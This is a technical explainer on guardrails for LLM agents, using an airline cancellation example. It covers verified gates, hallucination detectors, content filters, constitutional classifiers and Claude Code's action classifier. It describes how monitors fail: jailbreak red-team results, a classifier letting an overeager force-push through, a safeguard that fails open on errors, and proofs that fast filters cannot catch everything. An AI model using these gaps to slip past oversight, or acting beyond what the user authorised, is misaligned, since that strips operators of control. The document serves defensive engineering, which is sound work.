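Lahiri emphasizes that the model judged only 72% of all programs correctly, while 92% of the pipeline's verdicts were right. But the model's errors were mostly rejections of correct programs. It accepted far fewer programs than the pipeline did, and was right about those slightly more often. The pipeline's main advantage here is that it approves more correct code and produces a proof that others can inspect.

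The results also depend heavily on the model. The same pipeline produced proofs for 38 of the 103 buggy programs with GPT-5 mini and for five with GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs had a median length of seven lines, so success on large systems may be lower.

Eleven of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts contradicted the dataset's labels, ten of them over which inputs the program has to accept. One function converts a decimal number to binary, and its documentation doesn't exclude negative numbers. The pipeline refuted it with −3, for which the function returns the nonsense text "dbb11db". In two other cases, the model's translation allowed only whole numbers, so the proofs were valid but missed bugs that appeared in the Python programs only with fractions. In another case, the label was wrong and the proof was right.

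The eleventh disagreement had a different cause. A buggy function returned one more than the maximum of a list. When the model defined Python's `max` function in Dafny, it copied the code of the buggy program, so the definition contained the same bug and the proof succeeded.

The refund function could go wrong in the same way. If its documentation began "Refund an eligible booking", a model could reasonably infer that eligibility is a precondition. Dafny would then accept the proof, but the running function would still refund the three-day-old booking whenever a tool call requested it.

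### Proving the gate correct

A gate is a good candidate for formal verification because its code is short and its rule is already a formula. In interwhen's Lean version, an LLM writes a formal specification of the policy, a checking function for each rule, and a proof that the function matches the rule on every input. People then need to review the specification but not the function. For the airline, the specification could be:

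```
def Eligible (b : Booking) (now : Nat) : Prop :=
  ¬ b.flown ∧
    (now - b.createdAt ≤ 86400 ∨ b.airlineCancelled ∨
     b.business ∨ (b.insured ∧ b.covered))
```

The theorem to prove, for every booking b and time now, is:

gate b now = true ↔ Eligible b now

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", so the theorem rules out both misses, where the gate allows an ineligible booking, and false blocks, where it stops an eligible one.

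Both guarantees are relative to the specification, and this one mishandles creation times in the future. It uses `Nat`, Lean's type for the whole numbers from zero upwards, in which subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. If a time-zone error gives a booking a creation time in the future, `now - b.createdAt` is 0 and the booking counts as brand new. The theorem still holds, because the gate contains the same error as the specification. A reviewer has to know Lean fairly well to notice this.

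NOMOS, which also turns written policies into rules for a gate, relies on a fixed list of tested functions, structural checks and replayed conversations. These methods take less work than a proof and can reveal that a rule misrepresents the policy, which a proof against the rule cannot do. But they cover only the cases that somebody tried or recorded.

For a single rule like this, a proof adds little to careful testing. It becomes more useful when a gate combines dozens of rules, or when an engineer rewrites the code to make it faster. The proof applies only to the Lean function, so if the airline runs a Python copy, that copy needs its own tests or proof.

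Even a verified gate depends on correct inputs, so the creation time has to come from the booking record. interwhen can read a tool call's name and arguments with pattern matching, but it uses a language model to extract other facts from the text, and the proof does not cover mistakes in that step.

With the right inputs, engineers can combine the gate's proof with the refund function's. They give `Refund` the precondition `eligible(b, now)` and prove that every route to it goes through the gate. Because the gate allows only eligible bookings, the precondition always holds when `Refund` starts, unless the record changes after the gate checks it. The airline still needs a predicate guard for that case.

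## Detecting statements the model has made up

A gate can check a cancellation against the booking record, but much of what an airline assistant tells customers has no rule or field to check it against. Hallucination detection can help with these statements. However, people use the word "hallucination" for several different faults, and a detector for one can miss the others completely.

### Three meanings of "hallucination"

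A statement can be **false of the world**. "Your booking is an hour old" is false if the airline created the booking three days ago, even if the customer said otherwise. Detecting this kind of error requires evidence about the world, such as the booking record.

A statement can be **unsupported by the supplied sources**. If the policy in the prompt gives five to seven business days for a refund and the model answers three, the answer is unsupported even if the money arrives in three days. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the example of a source text that wrongly lists 2001 as Google's founding year. A model that answers "1998" is correct but unfaithful to its source.

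A statement can also be **unstable**, meaning the model's answer changes from run to run. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call answers that are wrong and arbitrary in this way "confabulations". When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

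Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, reserve the term for statements that lack support, either in the supplied text or in what the model should have learned in training. They treat whether a statement is true as a separate question. A company buying a detector should therefore ask which kind of error the vendor measured.

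| Method | Fault it targets | What it needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Unstable answers | Several runs of the model | Errors the model repeats |
| Source check | Unsupported statements | The source text | Errors in the source |
| Activation probe | False or unsupported statements, depending on its training labels | A model's internal values and labelled examples | Errors unlike those in its training |

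### Sampling and semantic entropy

If a model has no good basis for an answer, its answers often change from run to run. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of these answers varies.

1. **Sample.** The system runs the model on the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues used ten runs for short answers.
2. **Group.** A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "It takes a week" and "You'll have it in seven days" belong together.
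3. **Measure the spread.** If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose a customer asks what it costs to correct a misspelt name, which the policy in the prompt doesn't cover. Seven of ten answers say it is free, two say €50, and one says it is impossible:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten different meanings would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). If the airline's threshold were 0.5, the system would withhold the answer and perhaps pass the question to a human.

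If all ten answers say the correction is free, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, even if the airline charges €50. The calculation uses only the model's answers, so it cannot distinguish a fact from a mistake the model makes every time.

This is the simpler version of the method, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also weights the answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly. Grouping can also go wrong, as when they asked a model for the launch date of a television service and some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The system put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

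The system first splits a longer text into single claims. A model then writes questions that each claim would answer, and the system samples answers to those questions.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy based on exact wording averaged 0.69.

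Later tests have been less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors under one protocol, with five samples per question. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 for four Llama and Qwen models. On answers based on retrieved documents, it scored 0.51 to 0.61, which is close to guessing. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three older models and found that their link with hallucination was often weak.

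### Errors the model repeats

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured how common repeated errors are by asking four models each factual question three times. They counted a case as wrong if none of the three answers was correct, and as a repeat if at least two of the wrong answers agreed. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays.

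Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B repeated the same wrong answer in 59% to 77% of the cases they got wrong. Across all four models, disagreement between answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.34 to 0.55 when the same wrong answer was repeated.

Part of that difference arises because the researchers sorted the cases by agreement and then tested a detector that measures agreement. When they measured variation in the full responses in two other ways, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29. The share of repeats depends heavily on the model, so an airline would have to measure it for its own. For Dream 7B, which generates text by a different process, the share was only 16% to 30%.

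Long answers make the problem worse, because a model continues from what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on made-up claims that directly followed another made-up claim than on the first one in a run. If a reply begins with an invented loyalty scheme, the scheme's invented terms may be much the same in every sample.

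### Checking a statement against its sources

A source check tests whether the supplied text entails the statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the text is. A typical system splits the reply into statements, finds the relevant passage for each one, and runs a classifier on each pair. If any pair scores below a threshold, the system withholds the reply or sends it back for correction. In the refund example, the classifier would compare "three business days" with the policy's "five to seven" and give a low score.

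*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared several such checks on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that six models wrote from supplied texts. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages, which appeared in 35% of the 2,700 test responses. MiniCheck, a model built to judge entailment, had an AUROC of 0.66, while LettuceDetect, which marks individual unsupported words, had 0.86. LettuceDetect was trained on other examples from the same dataset, which probably explains part of its lead.

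LettuceDetect's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, was 0.79. If both were 79%, for example, LettuceDetect would catch 744 of the 942 unsupported responses and wrongly flag 198 of the 1,758 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 11%.

The choice of sources matters as much as the classifier. If the detector in the airline case checked statements against only the booking record and the policy, it could flag the false date, but it would also flag "You told me you are ill", which only the customer's message can support. The developer therefore has to decide which source to use for each kind of fact, with the record used for booking times and the conversation for what the customer said.

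A source check also cannot detect errors in its sources. If the airline's help page still gives last year's baggage fee, a reply that quotes that fee will pass the check even though it is wrong.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether a statement is made up. The simplest kind is linear:

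p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for a token, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because the model computes h anyway, the probe adds almost no delay and can flag a word as it appears.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training examples using web search. The table shows the share of errors each method caught in text from Llama-3.3-70B when the threshold allowed 10% false alarms. The last column is for a probe trained together with small changes to the model itself.

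| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 55% | 86% | 95% |

The 10% false-alarm rate applies to each correct detail, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the reply. If false alarms were independent, a reply with ten correct details would have a 65% chance of at least one, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. When they made a system stop answering at high scores, meaningfully reducing wrong answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

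Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes are also designed to detect invented things more than false relations between real ones, such as "Flight 482 goes to Lisbon" when the flight and the city both exist but the flight goes elsewhere.

The evidence on probes is mixed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that simple measures of a model's confidence in its output beat probes in every model tested above 410 million parameters, although probes could give a signal before the model had generated a word. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a probe called SAPLMA did very well at finding incorrect tool calls (AUROC 0.86 to 0.93) but much worse on summaries (0.57 to 0.67). No type of detector was best on every task, so a developer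 has to test detectors on the kind of text the system will produce.

An airline that rents a closed model cannot read its activations. Rathmayr and colleagues get around this by running the source, the question and the finished reply through a second, open model. A probe on the second model's activations had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth. Asking the same models directly whether the reply was supported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, so the activations evidently contain information missing from the models' answers.

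Averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised the AUROC to 0.92. But detectors, like gates, become less useful as errors become rarer. The probe's F1 score fell to 0.40 on responses from the two generators that made unsupported statements only about 10% of the time.

### Agreement with itself and agreement with the records

The term "consistency check" can refer to checking whether a model's outputs agree with each other (self-consistency) or whether a statement or action agrees with recorded facts and written rules (consistency with a domain model). The two are easy to confuse because they share this name.

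In the airline case, the system could ask the model ten times whether the customer may cancel. With the customer's message in the input, all ten answers might be "yes, because you booked an hour ago". The semantic entropy would be 0, but the gate would still reject the cancellation because the record shows that the booking is 72 hours old. Different answers don't imply a broken rule either. If the system asked ten times for a seat suggestion, the model could name ten different seats, all free and allowed.

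Disagreement can still be a useful reason to hold back an action when nobody has written rules for it. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use it for responses to cyberattacks. The model proposes three actions, such as disconnecting a server, and predicts how many more steps recovery would take after each one. If these predictions are T₁, T₂ and T₃, with average T̄, the consistency score is:

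λ = exp(−(0.9 / 3) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Predictions of 5, 5 and 5 give a score of 1, and the system chooses an action. Predictions of 4, 5 and 6 give a score of exp(−0.6), or about 0.55, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the system withholds the action. It then gets feedback, for example by trying the action on a virtual copy of the network, and the model proposes new actions.

Hammar and colleagues count an action as hallucinated if it doesn't help recovery, such as patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist. In tests on 25 incidents, 2% of actions were hallucinated with this check and 6% without it. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary.

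The threshold was set using 100 examples of hallucinated actions, so that at most 5% of such actions should get through. This guarantee holds only if new incidents resemble the examples, and attackers have a strong incentive to try something new. The score also compares predicted recovery times, not the actions themselves. Three proposals to wipe three different servers would score 1 if the model predicted five more steps to recovery after each, even if none of the servers was infected.

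### Keeping false facts out of memory

Many agents save facts from a conversation for later use. AWS warns in *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* that if one made-up fact enters a shared memory, every agent that reads it will treat it as true. Later outputs can then look consistent because they all rest on the same false premise.

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a check that runs before an agent saves a fact. A model rates five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports the fact, and the agent saves it only if the average is at least 0.7. Despite its name, the method mainly checks facts against their source, and it repeats the rating only to make the score more stable.

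ConsistencyGate was tested by planting errors in real conversations, such as changing "Caroline moved from Sweden" to "Caroline moved from Germany". Half of the test facts were false. Across four models and two sets of conversations, ConsistencyGate reduced the share of saved facts that were false by between 20% and 62%.

The share of correct facts that the check rejected varied widely. On LoCoMo-Contam, with the model Qwen2.5-32B, the check kept out 35 of 50 false facts but rejected 21 of 50 correct ones (42%). Many of these facts were only implied or were spread over several turns, and the check requires explicit support. On the other set, where speakers stated facts about themselves directly, it rejected only 3 of 41 correct facts but let in 22 of 41 false ones.

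Live use could be harder for the check. The researchers had already placed the correct facts in the memory that it searches for support, which a real agent could not do. False facts would also usually make up less than half of the total. If 50 of 1,000 facts were false and the LoCoMo-Contam rates held, the check would reject 35 false facts and 399 correct ones.

ConsistencyGate would probably save the airline customer's false booking time to memory, because it appears explicitly in the conversation. An agent that handles the customer's next complaint could then find "booked at 14:00 on 15 May" in memory and treat it as fact. Zhang and Li warn that users may assume facts that pass the check have been verified.

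### Supported but forbidden, invented but allowed

Even with better sources, a detector that looks for made-up facts does not check whether an action breaks a rule. Suppose the airline supplies the booking record, and the model writes, "You booked on 12 May and have asked for a refund, so I'll cancel the booking now." The record confirms the date, and the customer did ask for a refund. Ten samples might all contain the same sentence. The detector has nothing to flag, but the cancellation breaks the 24-hour rule.

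The opposite failure can get past a gate. Suppose another customer has a three-day-old economy booking with insurance that covers illness. The customer writes only "Please cancel my trip", and the model fills in "illness" as the reason. The eligibility formula then returns true and the gate allows the cancellation, even though the model invented the fact that made the customer eligible. A source check could catch this by comparing the reason with the conversation, in which the customer never mentioned being ill.

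Invented statements, such as the made-up offer to rebook at the old price, also get through when no rule covers their subject. Repeated sampling might catch that offer if its terms changed between runs.

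## Filtering text for forbidden content

Some text, such as another passenger's phone number or instructions for making a weapon, should not reach a customer even if it is true and well supported. Output filters block or edit such text. Developers often run similar filters on incoming text to stop forbidden requests before the model answers them.

### Patterns and formats

The simplest filters are pattern matchers. To find card numbers, a program can look for 13 to 19 digits in a row and then apply the Luhn test, a checksum that card issuers build into their numbers. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and then adds up all the digits. For a valid card number, the total is a multiple of 10. The total for the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 is 30, so the filter would hide it.

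About one in ten random numbers also passes. Airline ticket numbers have 13 digits, so this filter would hide roughly a tenth of them, and the affected customers would get a confirmation without a usable ticket number. The airline can mostly avoid this by also checking the first digits, which identify the card network.

Many access keys for online services begin with a fixed prefix, so they are easy to find too. A password can be almost any string, so no pattern describes it. It is safer to keep passwords out of the model's input.

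A format validator checks a text's structure, for example whether a refund message contains a booking number, an amount and a date. It catches a message with no amount but passes one with the wrong amount.

### Classifiers and judges

No pattern covers threats or dangerous medical advice, so developers train classifiers on labelled examples. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier whose weights are published, so any company can run it on its own computers. The Qwen team trained it on more than 1.19 million examples, in categories such as violence, self-harm and personal data. They paired dangerous prompts with harmless ones of similar wording, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. Otherwise, the classifier might have learned to treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

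Some classifiers still react too strongly to single words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a test on harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. Qwen3Guard and two other classifiers flagged more of these prompts as the number of such words grew, while the paper's own model flagged none.

Many of these classifiers, or guard models, also have fixed categories. *TRACE* (2026) lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard among those that do not accept user-defined categories. An airline that wants to block unauthorized promises of compensation could instead use a second LLM as a judge and give it a written policy. Staff can then change the policy without training a new model.

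Judges are slower than pattern matchers, especially if they reason before deciding. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a judge with 4 billion parameters, built to keep this delay short. The judge scored 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, compared with 88.8 for a general model with 26 billion parameters.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general models judge about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, and their results differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

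Small changes to the prompt can also change which errors a judge makes. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In four of them, the judge switched from mostly flagging text wrongly to mostly missing text it should have flagged, or the reverse.

Four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. These were mostly small models, and larger ones may do better.

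### Choosing a threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier.

Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the developer decides whether to block controversial text (strict mode) or allow it (loose mode). The table gives the F1 scores of its largest version on two public sets of prompts.

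| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |

The best mode differs because the people who labelled the two sets disagreed about what counts as harmful. A company should therefore choose its threshold using text its own staff have labelled.

The choice also depends on the cost of each error. Hu uses this formula:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

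Here π is the share of text that is harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. If 5% of the text is harmful and both errors count equally (λ = 1), R is about 0.12 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen raises more false alarms but misses only 9% of harmful items. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm (λ = 10), R is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen, so Qwen is the better choice.

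With no filter, FA is 0 and Miss is 1, so R = πλ. When the two errors are weighted equally, R is 0.05, which is lower than for either model, so a company can do worse with a poor filter than with none. When a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, R with no filter is 0.50.

### When harmful text is rare

Suppose an assistant sends a million replies, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 harmful replies and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. It misses the other 50 harmful replies.

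The table shows how strongly this result depends on the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless replies flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 24,975 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 16% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 66% |

Published false-alarm rates vary even more than this, partly because researchers measure them on different text. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, gives 0.01% for replies to mathematics, programming and science questions and general instructions. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, gives 2.3% to 2.8% for replies to ordinary chat messages and instructions. Versions of PGuard wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of harmless questions chosen because they resemble dangerous ones.

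These figures don't show which filter is better, because a geometry problem rarely resembles a request for a weapon. An airline would have to measure the rate on its own conversations, which include angry customers and questions about what passengers may carry on board.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that make a model answer most forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how a model generates training examples from a "constitution", a written account of permitted and forbidden content. Developers can respond to new threats by changing the constitution and generating new examples. One classifier checked the prompt, and another checked the reply as the model generated it. The system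 refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor. It reads the reply together with the conversation, because some replies are recognizably harmful only in context. It works in two stages:

1. A cheap linear probe, like those that detect made-up names, monitors every exchange as the protected model generates its reply.
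2. If the probe's score is above a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

An alarm in the first stage only triggers a closer look, so the developers can set the alarm threshold low without refusing many users. For a month, they ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

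The table compares it with earlier versions. The first row is a later implementation of the 2025 design, which explains its lower refusal rate. A "serious vulnerability" is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
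| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell by a large amount. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions before it, but its 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it wrongly blocks less than 0.05% of traffic.

The improvement in security is less certain, because the last figure is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average. Even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming independent attempts. The stronger evidence is that in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in even half the detail an unprotected model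 would give.

### Stopping a reply partway

Chat services usually display a reply as the model generates it. A filter that waits for the full reply either delays it or acts after the user has read it. PGuard and SingProbe avoid both problems by reading the model's activations during generation, as Anthropic's probe does. PGuard added 0.8% to 2.3% to the response time of a large model, and SingProbe added less than 0.5% overhead to serving one.

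Of the unsafe replies that *PGuard* detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. This figure may overstate its speed. *SingProbe Technical Report* points out that harmful content in most test sets begins near the start of the reply, so a filter can score well by reacting to the question. The SingProbe team therefore built a benchmark that includes replies with a long harmless opening. In their test of whether filters could distinguish harmful from harmless parts of a reply, SingProbe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the best version of Qwen3Guard had 0.89.

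### A classifier for actions

Classifiers can also judge tool calls before they run. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier decides whether riskier actions, such as shell commands, go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or tool results, which could contain injected instructions.

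A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

| Stages used | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 83% catch rate for overeager actions comes from the second row. The second stage greatly reduces false blocks but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. The false-block rate is based on 10,000 real tool calls, but the miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

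In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

A false block does little harm here because the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

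Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one approval request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. The 89% does not show an improvement on the earlier 83%, because an obviously dangerous command is easier to recognize than a helpful action that goes slightly too far.

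A classifier like this would probably approve the cancellation in the airline case, because the customer plainly asked for it. The classifier does not read tool results, so it would not receive the booking's creation time even if the model had looked up the booking first.

### A theoretical limit

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that filters that run much faster than the model cannot protect every possible model. Their first theorem shows that, for some possible models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They consider only faster filters because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and developers would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

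The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof that they are secure.

In another theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that when harm is hard to recognize from the text, a model could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. This holds even for output filters with more computing time than the model. They give the example of a complex business plan that would subtly exclude certain clients.

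Both theorems rule out a general guarantee for filters that have no access to the model's internal workings. They do not predict how often a filter on a real model will miss something, because they concern what is possible for some model, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their prompt-filter proofs are contrived. The theorems do not directly apply to probes that read activations, since these have some access to the model's internal workings, but that does not prove that probes are reliable.

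Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize, for example when the output contains a card number.

### Facts outside the text

In the airline case, the final reply might be, "I've cancelled your booking, and you'll receive €240 within five to seven business days." A filter passes this reply even if the airline doesn't owe the €240, because that depends on the booking's age, which the reply doesn't state.

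A filter that checks only the output text also cannot determine whether a statement is true or whether the user is authorized to receive it. "A second bag costs €30" is harmless text even if the fee is €50. "Ms Okafor is on the 9:40 flight to Lisbon" is useful if Ms Okafor asked, but it reveals private information if a stranger did.

A filter on the final reply also runs after the tools have acted. For some tools, the airline can fix this by filtering the call itself. For example, a filter can remove a card number from an email before the assistant's email tool sends it. That would not help with cancel_reservation, since the call contains only a booking number.

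## Putting the safeguards together and testing what they cover

An airline that uses all six safeguards has to decide in what order they act on a tool call and what happens when one of them breaks. It also needs to find out which actions go through them.

### The order of checks for one call

Formal verification takes place before deployment. After that, a call to cancel_reservation could go through these steps:

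| Step | What it reads | What the airline has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form of the call | The tool's definition | The program that passes on calls |
| 2. Permission check | The login session, the booking's owner, the permission policy | The login system and the policy engine |
| 3. Consistency check | The booking, the flight status, the insurance terms, the time | The booking database, the clock and the translated rules |
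| 4. Confirmation | The customer's answer to a question from the program | The program that asks |
| 5. Decision record | The results of steps 1 to 4 | The log's database |
| 6. Execution | The booking again, in the command that changes it | The database and the refund function |
| 7. Checks on the reply | The reply, the booking, the written policy | The detector's model and the filter's patterns |

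The sandbox limits the tools' processes throughout. It depends on the operating system and on a correct list of allowed addresses.

The permission check runs before the consistency check because a rejection includes a reason. If the consistency check ran first, a customer who typed a stranger's booking number could learn from that reason when the stranger booked. Confirmation comes later so that customers don't confirm a cancellation that the airline then refuses. The predicate guard in the database command is more important because the customer may take several minutes to answer.

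Order also matters within the permission check. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe in *Agentao* a program for running agents that applies fixed prohibitions first, then bans for the current task, then general rules. A broad rule that allows an action therefore cannot override a specific ban. They assume that the host application, the enforcement code and the operating system can be trusted, but not the model, the tools' output or written instructions. They have not measured how well the design works.

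The fifth step is easy to get wrong. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a system that approves a $450 refund just before its log database crashes and loses the last few seconds of entries. Many logs link each entry to the previous one with a hash, a short code computed from the contents, so that checking the hashes reveals later changes. But a log that has lost its newest entries still passes this check, because the links between the remaining entries are intact.

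Shaw tested a system that saves each decision to disk before releasing it. In 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a network failure or a full disk, the log contained every decision that a client received. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before they were on disk, crashes lost seven decisions, but the log still passed every integrity test.

The log contained 4,548 decisions that arrived too late for the client to use, so an entry does not prove the action took place. The airline should also log when each call starts and ends, as Jin and colleagues do. Saving every decision first limits speed to a median of about 58 decisions per second for one client company on Shaw's laptop, far more than an airline with 10,000 conversations a day would need.

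### When a check itself breaks

A check can crash, time out or return something the program cannot interpret. When that happens, a check that fails open lets the call go ahead, and one that fails closed blocks it.

Developers sometimes make a safeguard fail open without realizing it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agents call a model. One was an optional safeguard in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that uses a model to check whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The code allowed the tool call if the model's answer was empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model failed. Two later safeguards would have blocked the tool call if they had received an error, but the first had already turned the error into an ordinary "allow".

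A safeguard should fail closed when a wrong action is hard to undo and a delay does little harm. *PolicyGuard* describes a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding assistants. The filter blocks the prompt on any timeout, error or unknown verdict, because a leak can't be undone and a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous, especially for machines that move. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that failing closed may cause failures in time-critical work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a robot controller that rejects ordinary actions when a check fails but keeps a few pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping or asking a person for help.

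The airline should decide separately for each operation whether it fails open or closed when a safeguard is down. Cancellations should fail closed, since staff can process them later. But a customer who asks to cancel 23 hours after booking could miss the 24-hour limit during an outage, so the system should save the time of the request and staff should honour it. Booking lookups should also fail closed if the permission check is down, because the details are private. A question about the baggage allowance can fail open if the hallucination detector is down, preferably with a link to the official page.

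These choices have to be set in the actual configuration. The product that Shaw tested fails open by default, even for agents whose rules are supposed to block calls. Heavy traffic can have the same effect as a crash, because each server process in that product accepts at most 64 requests at once and turns away the rest without a decision. If the system fails open, those calls could go through unchecked.

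### Coverage

Coverage is the share of actions that go through a checkpoint. Suppose 90% of harmful actions go through a checkpoint that stops 99% of those that reach it. The checkpoint stops 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1% of all harmful actions, so 10.9% still happen. A perfect checkpoint would leave 10%. Raising coverage to 99% with the original checkpoint would leave only about 2%, so the airline should look for uncovered routes before it improves the checkpoint.

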